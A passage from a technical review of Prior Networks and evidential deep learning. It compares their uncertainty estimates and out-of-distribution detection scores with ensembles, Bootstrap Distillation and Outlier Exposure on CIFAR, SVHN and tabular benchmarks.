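If the spread has no correct value, we can still compare it with a sensible reference. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They suggest drawing many fresh datasets of size N, training an ordinary classifier on each and recording the predictions for an input. The distribution of these predictions shows how much the answer depends on which examples were in the training set. The distribution also depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser, and Jürgens and colleagues don't regard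 it as the one true measure of knowledge uncertainty. In practice, computing it requires a simulation that can supply fresh data.

They simulated a two-class problem with a single input between 0 and 1. All the training inputs were below 0.5, and the probability of class one followed a sine curve between 0.5 and 0.9. For datasets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples, they retrained an ordinary network 100 times and compared its predictions with the output of networks trained to predict a two-class Dirichlet distribution.

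Without a penalty, the Dirichlets nearly collapsed to a single point, and their parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. A penalty with λ = 0.01 made them wider, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Other values of λ between 0 and 0.5 didn't bring them noticeably closer to the reference.

Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as an "uncertainty budget" that sets how much total uncertainty the network's predictions can have across the training examples, regardless of how much the sample justifies. They also prove that for any data distribution, some λ and some input give a mismatch with the reference. This result is weak because it leaves open whether another λ would work. The formula for the fixed target suggests why no λ would work in general. A suitable β can match the reference for one effective number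 of labels, but common and rare kinds of input need different widths, and the in-domain loss gives them the same precision.

The simulated networks had no outlier training set, so they were not Prior Networks, and their behaviour in the empty half of the range doesn't show what one would do there. The outlier term makes the precision vary between inputs. Where outliers are much denser than in-domain data, the precision exceeds K by approximately

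(β/γ) × p_in(x)/p_out(x)

If the outliers are spread evenly, p_out(x) is constant, and in sparse regions this excess is proportional to the in-domain density, as is the expected number of training examples near x. A Prior Network would therefore resemble a posterior that counts nearby labels in those regions. In dense regions the excess levels off at β, and the factor β/γ doesn't depend on N in either case. An ideal Prior Network could thus rank inputs much as a posterior does, but on the wrong scale. This resemblance depends on evenly spread outliers, which aren't feasible for images.

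### Taking the spread from many networks

Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the point estimate of the weights, which a reviewer of the original Prior Network paper had also raised concerns about. They propose restoring the missing model uncertainty with a method called Bootstrap Distillation.

They train 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a different random 80 per cent of the training images. They then train a single network to output, for each training image, the Dirichlet distribution that best fits the 100 predictions. The loss is the forward KL divergence, which is suitable here because the classifiers' predictions are samples of class probabilities.

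The mutual information of the resulting network fell steadily as the training set grew, as it should, but its exact size is less certain. For a simple frequency, the standard deviation of estimates from random 80 per cent subsets shrinks at the right rate as the dataset grows, but it is only half that of estimates from fresh datasets of the full size. With neural networks, differences in starting weights add further variation.

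The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 with mutual information as the score. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and the last column uses distorted CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | TinyImageNet | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network (reverse KL) | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Belief Matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Bootstrap Distillation | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

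The average for Bootstrap Distillation is only about half a point above that for Belief Matching, whose uncertainty has no valid interpretation according to the same paper. Better-founded uncertainty thus barely improved detection here. Learning from many networks had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-100, where a network distilled from an ordinary ensemble of 100 networks averaged 75.7, compared with 70.6 for both Belief Matching and the Prior Network. Its classification accuracy was also higher, at 65 per cent compared with 54 and 58 per cent for the other two.

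The Prior Network's scores on CIFAR-10 are surprisingly low, given that it was the only method in the table trained on outliers, which came from CIFAR-100. Nandy and colleagues had reported about 98 for the same loss with TinyImageNet as the test outliers. Shen and colleagues attribute such conflicts to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using the mean and variance of each training batch. Removing these layers improved the Prior Network's detection. Shen and colleagues also compressed each image to six numbers before the final layers, and selected the Prior Network by validation accuracy because its losses fluctuated. The comparison shows that outlier training is sensitive to such choices, and it is poor evidence that outliers don't help.

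On two-dimensional artificial data, the ranking was different. Belief Matching could not distinguish the region with data from the region without it, but methods that trained on outliers or estimated the data's density could.

Bootstrap Distillation also has a limitation. Its loss covers only the training images, so it doesn't train the final network to match the 100 classifiers on unfamiliar images, such as a shoe, even when the classifiers disagree about them.

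### Is a true posterior flat on unfamiliar inputs?

For unfamiliar inputs, a Prior Network is trained to output a flat Dirichlet, on the assumption that an ideal Bayesian would spread belief over the whole simplex. Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee this. The likelihood of a classifier's weights is a product of terms p(y|x, θ), one for each training example, so it measures how well the weights predict labels and contains no information about which inputs are common. What the posterior implies for an unfamiliar input depends on the prior and the architecture.

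Logistic regression with one weight shows that the distribution of predictions under a posterior can be far from flat. Let the logit of class one at position t be wt, and let the posterior for w be normal with mean m and standard deviation s. As t grows, the probability of class one approaches 1 for every positive w and 0 for every negative w, so the predictions cluster near 0 and 1.

If m = s, 84 per cent of the draws assign nearly all the probability to one class and the rest assign it to the other. The mutual information then approaches 0.44, compared with 0.19 for the flat two-class Dirichlet. If m = 3s, 99.9 per cent of the draws favour the same class, and the mutual information approaches 0.01. Where the classes overlap, s shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so nine times as much data moves the model from the first case to the second. In this model, more labels for familiar inputs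 make an exact Bayesian more certain about inputs unlike any of them.

A more flexible model can behave better. If the prior treats the logits at distant inputs as unrelated, the training labels give no information about logits far from the data, so the posterior there equals the prior. With two classes and a normal prior on the logit, a standard deviation of about 1.8 makes the distribution over probabilities nearly flat. With a standard deviation of 10, about 65 per cent of draws give one class a probability above 99 per cent, and the mutual information is 0.56. This second posterior resembles the Dirichlets that Nandy and colleagues trained for outliers, which concentrate at the corners of the simplex. Either shape can be a correct Bayesian answer, depending on the standard deviation chosen for the prior.

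Bengs and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that knowledge uncertainty increases when a learner is allowed a wider range of models, so it is not a property of the data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes the plausible models will come to agree on familiar inputs as the data grow, while still disagreeing on unfamiliar ones. The logistic example violates this assumption.

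The designers of a Prior Network therefore train it directly to give the flat output on outliers that they would like a posterior over its weights to produce, rather than to imitate what that posterior would actually produce. This may be an advantage for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because exact inference with a badly chosen prior could do worse.

### Can labels test the spread?

One reply to the critics is to drop the Bayesian interpretation and keep the method. Jürgens and colleagues accept that out-of-distribution detection needs only relative scores, and suggest that this is why such methods do it well. Shen and colleagues also regard them as efficient detectors. The reply is weaker when the size of the uncertainty estimate matters. For example, someone deciding whether to buy more labels for a familiar kind of image would want to know how much uncertainty those labels could remove,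 and the preset width doesn't measure that.

A second reply is that the spread might be testable. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a criterion for two-class problems called epistemic calibration. It groups together all inputs for which a model outputs the same distribution over probabilities. The model is epistemically calibrated if, in every group, the observed frequency of class one equals the distribution's mean. Equivalently, the average squared distance between the observed frequency and probabilities drawn from the distribution must equal the distribution's variance.

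The second version sounds like a test of the variance, but it isn't one. If r is the observed frequency and Q has mean m and variance v, the average squared distance is

(r − m)² + v

Subtracting v leaves (r − m)², which doesn't depend on the spread. A classifier that outputs a point mass at the correct probability therefore gets a perfect score after any number of labels. A Prior Network with β = 100 gets a nearly perfect one. For an input with a true probability of 0.9, its best output is (91, 11), which has a mean of 0.892 and an error of 0.00006. This is consistent with Hoarau's own theorem, which shows that the spread in an epistemically calibrated model provides no information about the label beyond what the mean provides.

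The criterion is still stricter than ordinary calibration, which pools all inputs with the same mean. It can detect when a model's predictions are reliable where its members agree but biased where they disagree. Hoarau turned CIFAR-10 into ten binary tasks, each separating one class from the rest, and compared several Bayesian and ensemble methods. Monte Carlo dropout and a variant that drops individual connections did well. Random forests did worst of the methods the criterion was designed for.

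Testing the spread itself requires more than one label per input. Suppose again that a network outputs the same two-class Dirichlet, with a mean of 0.5, for a group of inputs. The true probability of class one may be 0.5 for every input, or 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. Single labels are evenly split in both cases. With two independent labels per input, both labels are class one for 25 per cent of the inputs in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

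A network is higher-order calibrated if, for every group of inputs that receive the same output, that output matches the actual spread of true probabilities in the group. If each input has two independent labels, the share of inputs with both labels in class one is the average of the squared probability, which together with the mean determines the variance. Each further label per input determines one more moment of the distribution. A Dirichlet (51, 51) implies a share of 25.2 per cent, so a Prior Network with this output would pass if the true probabilities were all close to one half and fail badly if they were widely spread.

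This falls outside the argument of Bengs and colleagues because their forecaster receives one label at a time. It also changes the meaning of the spread, which now represents uncertainty about which of several indistinguishable inputs the network has received, rather than about what it would have learned from a larger training set. Both kinds of calibration assume that every input has a correct label or a true probability for each class. The photograph of a shoe has neither for a digit classifier, so neither can be used to test whether a flat Dirichlet is the right response to it.

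## Experiments with a well-chosen outlier set

Experiments can test whether a Prior Network ranks unfamiliar inputs as more uncertain than familiar ones, even though single labels can't show whether its Dirichlet has the right width. Malinin and Gales tested this under favourable conditions, with training outliers that lay close to the in-domain data. Their networks usually beat the alternatives, often by a wide margin. Most of the rival methods weren't trained on the outliers, however, so it is harder to tell how much of the advantage came from the Prior Network and how much from the outliers.

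### Three clusters in the plane

Malinin and Gales began their 2018 experiments with artificial data. They drew points from three normal distributions, one per class, with equally spaced centres and the same standard deviation σ in every direction. At σ = 1 the clusters are separate, and at σ = 4 they overlap heavily. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units. Since the distributions are known, Bayes' rule gives the true label probabilities at every point, so one can check the network's data uncertainty everywhere, which is impossible with photographs.

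When the clusters were separate, maps of entropy and differential entropy looked the same, low over the data and high elsewhere. When the clusters overlapped, entropy was high both where the classes mixed and far from the data, while differential entropy was low over all the data and high outside it. Both measures came from the same network, trained on one set of outliers, so extra data can't explain why they differ. The difference comes from the precision, which affects differential entropy but not entropy.

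In 2019 Malinin and Gales repeated the overlapping case with the ring of outliers described earlier, to compare the two directions of the KL divergence. Besides the fault in mutual information, forward KL gave uniform data uncertainty across all three clusters, although the true value varies. With reverse KL, data uncertainty correctly peaked where the classes overlap. Differential entropy was low inside the ring and high outside it with either loss, but it followed the class boundaries more closely with reverse KL. This is consistent with the Dirichlets calculated earlier, where differential entropy rises between a clear input and a fully ambiguous one by 3.8 nats under reverse KL and 3.1 under forward KL.

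These results show that the method can work as designed when outliers enclose the data. However, the results are visual, with no scores, and enclosing the data with outliers is practical only in a few dimensions.

### The 2018 image tests

For CIFAR-10, Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100 as the outlier training set and VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, for every method. The test outliers were SVHN, TinyImageNet, LSUN (photographs of ten kinds of scene) and CIFAR-100 images held out of training. The table gives AUROC. The 2018 paper reports no repeated runs or error bars.

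| Method and score | SVHN | LSUN | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, entropy | 90.8 | 91.4 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 83.7 | 89.3 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| Prior Network, entropy | 98.2 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 95.7 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 98.5 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The Prior Network was trained with outliers from CIFAR-100. It scored only about a point lower on LSUN and TinyImageNet than on new CIFAR-100 images, so what it learned from CIFAR-100 carried over to the other two datasets.

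The fourth row is the most informative because its score, entropy, needs only a softmax output. By this score, the Prior Network beat the standard network by 7.4 points on SVHN, 3.0 on LSUN and 5.6 on TinyImageNet. Switching to differential entropy added only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore present in the ordinary class probabilities, which suggests that it came from training on outliers and that the Dirichlet contributed little. Malinin and Gales also noted the small benefit of differential entropy and attributed it to the low data uncertainty of CIFAR-10, whose classes are distinct. Their experiment with noisy digits supports that explanation, because the choice of measure mattered a great deal there.

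The Prior Network scored even higher with the other in-domain datasets. With SVHN as in-domain data and CIFAR-10 as training outliers, it scored between 99.8 and 100.0 on four sets of test outliers, compared with 95.4 to 97.1 for Monte Carlo dropout using mutual information. On MNIST, it trained on synthetic outliers instead of a second collection of real images, and still scored 99.7 on the Semeion digits, compared with 95.4 for dropout.

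Outlier training helped much less with detecting mistakes on familiar images. On CIFAR-10 the Prior Network identified its own misclassifications with an AUROC of 92.2, against 92.4 for the standard network. Malinin and Gales emphasised AUPR, which rose from 48.7 to 52.7. However, the Prior Network made slightly more errors, and AUPR tends to rise with the share of positives, which here are the misclassifications. On MNIST the AUPR rose from 26.6 to 43.6 while the error rate rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, so part of that apparent gain comes from the higher error rate.

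### The 2019 comparison with ensembles

In the follow-up, which used stronger baselines, Malinin and Gales trained five VGG-16 networks of each type from different random seeds and also combined the five standard networks into an ensemble. The training outliers again came from CIFAR-100. The scores below are AUROCs based on mutual information, and the ranges are two standard deviations over the five runs. The ensemble has no range because there was only one.

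| Method | SVHN | LSUN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 89.5 | 93.2 | 90.3 |
| Prior Network, forward KL | 97.8 ± 1.1 | 91.6 ± 1.7 | 92.4 ± 0.9 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 98.2 ± 1.1 | 95.7 ± 0.9 | 95.7 ± 0.7 |

The reverse-KL network outperformed the ensemble on every test by more than chance variation between runs would explain, and it used a fifth of the computation per prediction. The forward-KL network did worse than the ensemble on LSUN, even with access to outliers.

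Scoring the ensemble by mutual information probably lowered its results. In 2018, Monte Carlo dropout did worse with mutual information than with entropy on all four CIFAR-10 tests, by nearly 7 points on SVHN. A single standard network using entropy scored 90.8 on SVHN that year, higher than the 2019 ensemble of five. The two experiments used the same architecture and number of training passes, but slightly different optimisers. Scoring the ensemble by entropy might have closed some of the gap, though probably not all 8.7 points on SVHN.

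The larger problem is that the ensemble trained only on CIFAR-10, while the Prior Network also trained on 50,000 photographs that served as out-of-distribution examples. Because the comparison changes both the loss and the data, it can't separate their effects. It answers the practical question of whether a Prior Network with good outliers is a better detector than an ensemble without them, but not whether a Prior Network makes better use of outliers than other methods would.

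### How unfamiliar are the test images?

CIFAR-100 also resembles TinyImageNet, one of the test outlier sets. Both consist of small colour photographs of animals, vehicles and household objects, so training a network to give a flat Dirichlet on one should help it do the same on the other. SVHN is a better test of transfer because its close-ups of house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-100, and the Prior Network did best there.

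TinyImageNet has a further flaw as an out-of-distribution test set for CIFAR-10: it includes several breeds of cat and dog, and CIFAR-10 has a class for each animal. If a tenth of TinyImageNet's images belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, a detector that relied only on image content could do no better than chance on that tenth, so its AUROC would be at most 95. A higher score would mean the detector was responding to something else, such as the style of the photographs.

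Resizing is one possible cue. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, shrank LSUN and TinyImageNet photographs to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels to make test sets that many later papers used. Tack and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that faulty resizing had left artificial noise in these images. To show its effect, they built a detector that measured only an image's smoothness. It detected the standard test sets surprisingly well but failed on versions they had resized properly.

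*Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) resized the original LSUN photographs with several interpolation methods and ran existing detectors on each version. Nearest-neighbour interpolation, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest, came closest to the standard test set and produced unusually low error rates. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) suggests that networks can easily learn traces of resizing. Its classifiers correctly identified which collection an image came from 84 to 87 per cent of the time on ordinary images, and 88 to 89 per cent of the time when they saw only the difference between each image and a copy that had been shrunk and enlarged again. That difference also contains the image's finest detail, so resizing may not account for all of the accuracy.

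It is unclear how much this affects the Prior Network results. Malinin and Gales shrank TinyImageNet themselves, from 64 to 32 pixels a side, with bilinear interpolation. Depending on the software, that either averages each block of four pixels or keeps one and drops the other three. Dropping pixels leaves much stronger traces. Their paper gives no resizing method for LSUN.

Resizing is somewhat less of a concern for the CIFAR-10 networks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images come from the same collection and are the same size, so the outlier loss did not train the network to detect resizing. Traces of resizing in the test images could still have raised every network's scores, but that would help the standard network too.

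The results for the 2019 networks trained on CIFAR-100 are more suspicious. Their training outliers were TinyImageNet images, and they scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on LSUN but only 57.8 on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet and LSUN images both have to be shrunk to CIFAR's size, so a network that had learned to recognise shrunken images would produce this pattern. Malinin and Gales attributed the low CIFAR-10 score to weak classification and unsuitable outliers, and did not test whether resizing affected the results.

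### Adversarial images as outliers

An adversarial image is an ordinary image with a change, usually too small for people to notice, that makes a network mislabel it. Malinin and Gales also trained Prior Networks with such images in place of the outlier set. The network should still label these images correctly, so their target was a wide Dirichlet leaning towards the correct class rather than a flat one, with a parameter of 2 for that class and 1 for each of the others. With ten classes, this target gives the correct class a probability of 0.18 and has a precision of 11, compared with 110 for the target of a natural image.

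Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of natural images and pick a wrong class at random for each.
2. Compute how the loss for a sharp Dirichlet at the wrong class changes with each pixel, and move every pixel one step in the direction that lowers it. The size of the step is random, typically up to about 30 of the 256 brightness levels.
3. Train on both versions with reverse KL, using the sharp target for the natural images and the wide one for the altered images, which have 30 times the weight.

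When the alteration is tiny, the network can't distinguish the two versions, so its output falls between their targets. The averaging rule for reverse KL gives a value of 1 + (100 + 30 × 1)/31, or about 5.2, for the correct class. The precision is then about 14, much closer to the target for altered images.

In the test, the attacker knew the network and the detection method, and could take up to 1,000 small steps. The attacker tried to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes and leave the rest of the output unchanged, so that the label would be wrong but the uncertainty would look normal. The other networks tested included a standard network, one trained on adversarial images in the usual way, and Monte Carlo dropout versions of both. This comparison is fairer than the earlier ones because some of these other networks had also been trained on altered images.

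Malinin and Gales evaluated attacks by their joint success rate, which counts an attack only if it changes the label and escapes detection. They set the detection threshold so that this rate equals the share of natural images wrongly rejected. The worst possible value is 0.5, where every attack changes the label and detection is no better than guessing. After 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.5 for all the other methods and 0.25 for the Prior Network. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller. Attacks built on a separately trained copy of the network failed entirely on both datasets.

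A rate of 0.25 is an improvement, but the system is still far from secure, because it would reject a quarter of genuine images and let a quarter of attacks through. Malinin and Gales claim only that attacks require more computation.

Even that claim depends on the attack. Matching the class probabilities also matches their entropy, which was the detection score for the networks without dropout. The Prior Network's score was mutual information, which also depends on the precision, and the main attack did not control the precision. Malinin and Gales tried matching the whole Dirichlet, but that attack was less successful. They suggest that it is hard to optimise because sharp Dirichlets at different corners overlap so little. An attacker who found an easier way to match the precision might do better. Malinin and Gales left two well-known families of attack, which measure the size of the alteration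 differently, for future work.

### Later attacks

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked the uncertainty estimate directly. They altered CIFAR-10 images to raise their differential entropy, making familiar images look unfamiliar. In a separate test, they altered SVHN images to lower it. They tested an ordinary reverse-KL Prior Network, with CIFAR-100 as outliers, against three models that also output Dirichlets but trained without outliers: the Posterior Network, a network distilled from an ensemble, and an evidential network trained on squared error. The table gives AUPR when only the CIFAR-10 images were altered. The radius is the largest total change to an image.

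| Method | No attack | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network | 54.4 | 40.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |
| Posterior Network | 81.8 | 64.3 | 22.4 | 16.9 |
| Distilled ensemble | 82.8 | 71.4 | 28.9 | 15.4 |
| Evidential network | 80.3 | 62.4 | 21.7 | 16.5 |

Every method failed at small radii, and altering the SVHN images instead had much the same effect. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were the positive class and the 26,032 SVHN images were the negative class, guessing would score about 28 and a completely reversed ranking would score 15.4, which is the lowest value found.

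The first column is just as surprising. Before any attack, the only network trained on outliers was by far the worst detector, although Malinin and Gales had reported near-perfect detection for the same pair of datasets. Part of the reason may be that Malinin and Gales used a target of 101 for the correct class, while Kopetzki and colleagues describe a usual value of 10, which leaves a smaller gap between the targets for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

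The Prior Network was more robust to attacks on the label. At a radius of 0.5, its AUPR for separating correct from incorrect predictions was 37.6, while the best of the others scored 18.1. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that training on outliers is a mild form of robust training. But the scores on unaltered images were all above 92, which implies that correct predictions were the positive class. A network that classifies more images correctly under attack would then get a higher AUPR even if its uncertainty were no more informative.

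Kopetzki and colleagues also tried to make the networks more robust by training on noisy or attacked images. To measure robustness, they added random noise to each input many times and took the majority classification, familiar or unfamiliar. A large enough majority guarantees that no alteration within a certain radius can change that classification. At the lowest noise level, the normally trained Prior Network correctly certified 83.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images as familiar but only 3.7 per cent of SVHN images as unfamiliar. After training with noise, the figures were 1.5 and 97.5 per cent, so the network had switched from accepting almost all images to rejecting almost all of them. The other three methods kept a better balance after the same training, certifying at least 58 per cent of each group. The researchers did not test the 2019 adversarial version of the Prior Network, so the evidence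 for its robustness still comes from its inventors' own attacks.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To separate the effect of the method from that of the outlier data, an experiment would train each kind of network with and without the same outliers. It would include an ordinary classifier trained to give uncertain predictions on outliers, and an ensemble of such classifiers. All networks would have the same architecture, training time and tuning effort, and each method could use the uncertainty score that worked best for it on validation data. The test outliers would come from several sources, go through the same image processing as the in-domain data and contain none of its classes.

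No study appears to have run the whole experiment, but two cover parts of it. Shen and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the outliers, because their Prior Network and Belief Matching models used the same architecture and in-domain loss. The Prior Network scored much lower than Belief Matching on CIFAR-10, which, taken at face value, would mean that outliers do serious harm.

The Prior Network's outlier training seems to have failed in their experiments, so the comparison is weak evidence about what outliers contribute when that training succeeds. On CIFAR-100, the training outliers came from TinyImageNet, yet the Prior Network scored only 61.6 on test images from that collection, compared with 71.4 for Belief Matching, which was trained on none of its images. A network that had learned its outlier task should have detected those test images easily. On CIFAR-10, the scores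 also varied widely between runs, by 6.9 points either way on SVHN.

In the second study, by Nandy and colleagues, training succeeded, and the comparison method, outlier exposure, was also trained on outliers. The reverse-KL Prior Network scored slightly below outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, so it did not show the advantage that Malinin and Gales had measured over methods trained without outliers.

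## Experiments with a poor outlier set or none

CIFAR-100 was a nearly ideal outlier set for CIFAR-10 because the two come from the same source. When Malinin and Gales trained networks to classify CIFAR-100, they used TinyImageNet as the outlier set, and the networks failed badly on one of three tests. Other researchers have since trained Prior Networks with random noise as the outliers, and a larger number of studies compare outlier sets of different kinds and sizes for ordinary classifiers.

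### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

The 2019 test compared a reverse-KL Prior Network with an ensemble of five ordinary networks trained without outliers. The table gives AUROC based on mutual information.

| Method | SVHN | LSUN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five, no outliers | 78.9 | 85.6 | 76.5 |
| Prior Network, TinyImageNet outliers | 84.8 | 100.0 | 57.8 |

Using TinyImageNet as the outlier training set helped the Prior Network with house numbers and scenes, but on CIFAR-10 it did little better than guessing and scored 19 points below the ensemble.

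Malinin and Gales blamed the classifier and the outliers rather than the loss. They expected detection to improve with a network that classified CIFAR-100 more accurately and with outliers that contrasted more usefully with CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy can't explain much of the gap between the Prior Network and the ensemble, because the Prior Network mislabelled 28.1 per cent of CIFAR-100 test images and the ensemble mislabelled 26.9 per cent.

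The choice of outliers is a better explanation. The precision that minimizes the loss for an image depends on how common such images are in CIFAR-100 compared with TinyImageNet. CIFAR-10 images have the same source, size and processing as CIFAR-100 images, so a network trained to separate CIFAR-100 from TinyImageNet will tend to give them high precision. The binary classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages had a similar weakness when tested on CIFAR-100. Having a hundred classes adds to the difficulty, because the target precision for in-domain images is then only twice that for outliers.

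### Random noise as outliers

Charpentier and colleagues compared their Posterior Network with Prior Networks that used uniform noise, images with random pixel values, as out-of-distribution training data. For MNIST, they also trained a Prior Network with FashionMNIST, clothing pictures in the same format as the digits, in place of the noise. The test outliers were FashionMNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. In another test, they left the pixel values of these images between 0 and 255 instead of rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1 used in training.

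Their score is AUPR with in-domain images as the positive class, so a score of 50 does not correspond to random guessing. If they tested 14,000 digits against all 70,000 images in each outlier collection, which fits the lowest scores they report, guessing would score about 17 and a completely reversed ranking about 9. The uncertainty measure is the precision for Prior Networks and the variance of the predictions for the other two methods.

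| Method | Training outliers | KMNIST | FashionMNIST | KMNIST, unscaled | FashionMNIST, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse KL | Noise | 53.8 | 72.2 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | FashionMNIST | 78.1 | 100.0 | 9.1 | 87.5 |
| Prior Network, forward KL | Noise | 93.4 | 98.2 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None | 93.0 | 95.0 | 32.0 | 27.5 |
| Ensemble | None | 96.5 | 96.8 | 42.3 | 37.7 |

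The reverse-KL network trained on noise did better than chance on ordinary images but far worse than methods that had seen no outliers. Training on FashionMNIST instead gave perfect detection of other FashionMNIST images. It also raised the KMNIST score by 24 points, but left it well below the scores of dropout and the ensemble. All these networks classified digits with at least 99 per cent accuracy, so poor classification does not explain the low detection scores.

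Noise can't be the whole reason either, because the forward-KL network trained on the same noise did about as well as dropout and the ensemble. Charpentier and colleagues don't explain the difference. The difference is surprising because forward KL is the loss with the known fault, though clean digits rarely trigger it.

Both networks trained on noise were more confident about nearly every unscaled image than about nearly any digit, as the theorem on distant inputs would suggest. Multiplying the pixel values moves an image outward along a line from the origin. Training on ordinary FashionMNIST images seems to have lowered the network's confidence along most of the lines through those images, but not along the lines through KMNIST images.

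The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret because the Prior Networks also classified badly. The next table shows results for the VGG-16 architecture, with SVHN as the test outliers. Guessing would score about 30.

| Method | Training outliers | Share of data used for training | Accuracy | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse KL | Noise | 60% | 64.8 | 49.4 |
| Prior Network, forward KL | Noise | 60% | 27.5 | 43.2 |
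| Monte Carlo dropout | None | 60% | 82.8 | 53.6 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | Noise | 79% | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | CIFAR-100 | 79% | 88.2 | 73.4 |
| Ensemble | None | 79% | 91.3 | 75.1 |

Malinin and Gales had reported 92.5 per cent accuracy for the reverse-KL network. A network that gets a third of its labels wrong has not learned the in-domain data well, so poor training may explain part of its failure to detect house numbers.

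Replacing noise with CIFAR-100 raised accuracy by 28 points, with the architecture and data split unchanged. The loss doesn't explain this gain, because noise and photographs don't overlap, so the ideal output for a photograph is the same whether the outlier set is noise or empty. The cause must lie in the optimisation. Batch normalisation is one possible cause, since this version of VGG-16 used it and Shen, Ryu and colleagues blamed it for similar failures. But a smaller convolutional network, whose description mentions no batch normalisation, reached only 62.9 per cent accuracy with noise, against 71.7 per cent for dropout.

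Malinin had advised against using noise as the outlier set for photographs, so the experiment doesn't refute his recommendations. It does show what can happen to someone who has no better data.

### Missing classes in tabular data

Charpentier and colleagues also ran two tests on tables of measurements, for which it is harder to find a second dataset to supply outliers. Each record in Sensorless Drive has 49 measurements of electric motor currents and belongs to one of 11 classes. Each record in Segment has 18 measurements of an image region and belongs to one of 7 classes. The researchers removed two classes from Sensorless Drive and one from Segment, and used the removed records as test outliers.

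The table includes an ablation that removes the density estimate from the paper's own method, leaving a network that outputs a Dirichlet and trains only on in-domain data. Its loss corresponds to reverse KL with β = 100,000, so the network comes close to a Prior Network without outliers. The last row is based on the assumptions that every record from the removed classes was used in the test and that the classes are equal in size.

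| Method | Training outliers | Sensorless Drive | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse KL | Noise | 38.1 | 51.0 |
| Prior Network, forward KL | Noise | 33.2 | 57.1 |
| Dirichlet network | None | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Ensemble | None | 50.6 | 58.1 |
| Guessing | – | 47 | 55 |

None of these methods did much better than guessing, and the Dirichlet network without outliers ranked the removed classes as more familiar than most of the in-domain data. Its accuracy was only 55 per cent on Sensorless Drive, but it failed just as clearly on Segment, where its accuracy was 93 per cent. The reverse-KL Prior Network scored below guessing on Sensorless Drive despite an accuracy of 99.4 per cent. The task is possible, since the complete Posterior Network scored 88.7 on the same dataset. Uniform noise in 49 dimensions almost never resembles a motor reading, so the networks probably learned nothing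 from it about the region where the missing classes lie.

### Outlier Exposure

Most of the evidence on choosing outliers comes from ordinary classifiers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed training them with the loss

E_in[ −ln p(y | x) ] + λ E_out[ −(1/K) Σ_c ln p(c | x) ]

The second term pushes the class probabilities for outliers towards equal values. It depends only on the mean prediction, so unlike the Prior Network loss, it doesn't determine the precision. The ideal outputs of both methods depend on the same density ratio, so findings about outliers should largely apply to Prior Networks too, though nobody has checked most of them there.

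Hendrycks and colleagues first trained each image classifier normally and then fine-tuned it with this loss, usually for ten passes, with λ = 0.5. They tuned nothing on the test outliers and chose λ using validation outliers they made from noise and from distorted in-domain images, such as images with shuffled patches.

For the CIFAR networks, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after the researchers removed every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For larger photographs, they used the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes, without the thousand classes in the usual version. The table gives AUROC averaged over all test outliers, and then for one test set that closely resembles the in-domain data.

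| In-domain data | Average, before | Average, after | Similar test set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | Other ImageNet classes | 72.8 | 97.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5 | 90.6 | Places69 (other scenes) | 61.5 | 63.1 |

The averages rose in every case, but results on two of the four similar test sets hardly improved. Places69 contains types of scene missing from Places365, and training against ImageNet pictures did little to help recognise them.

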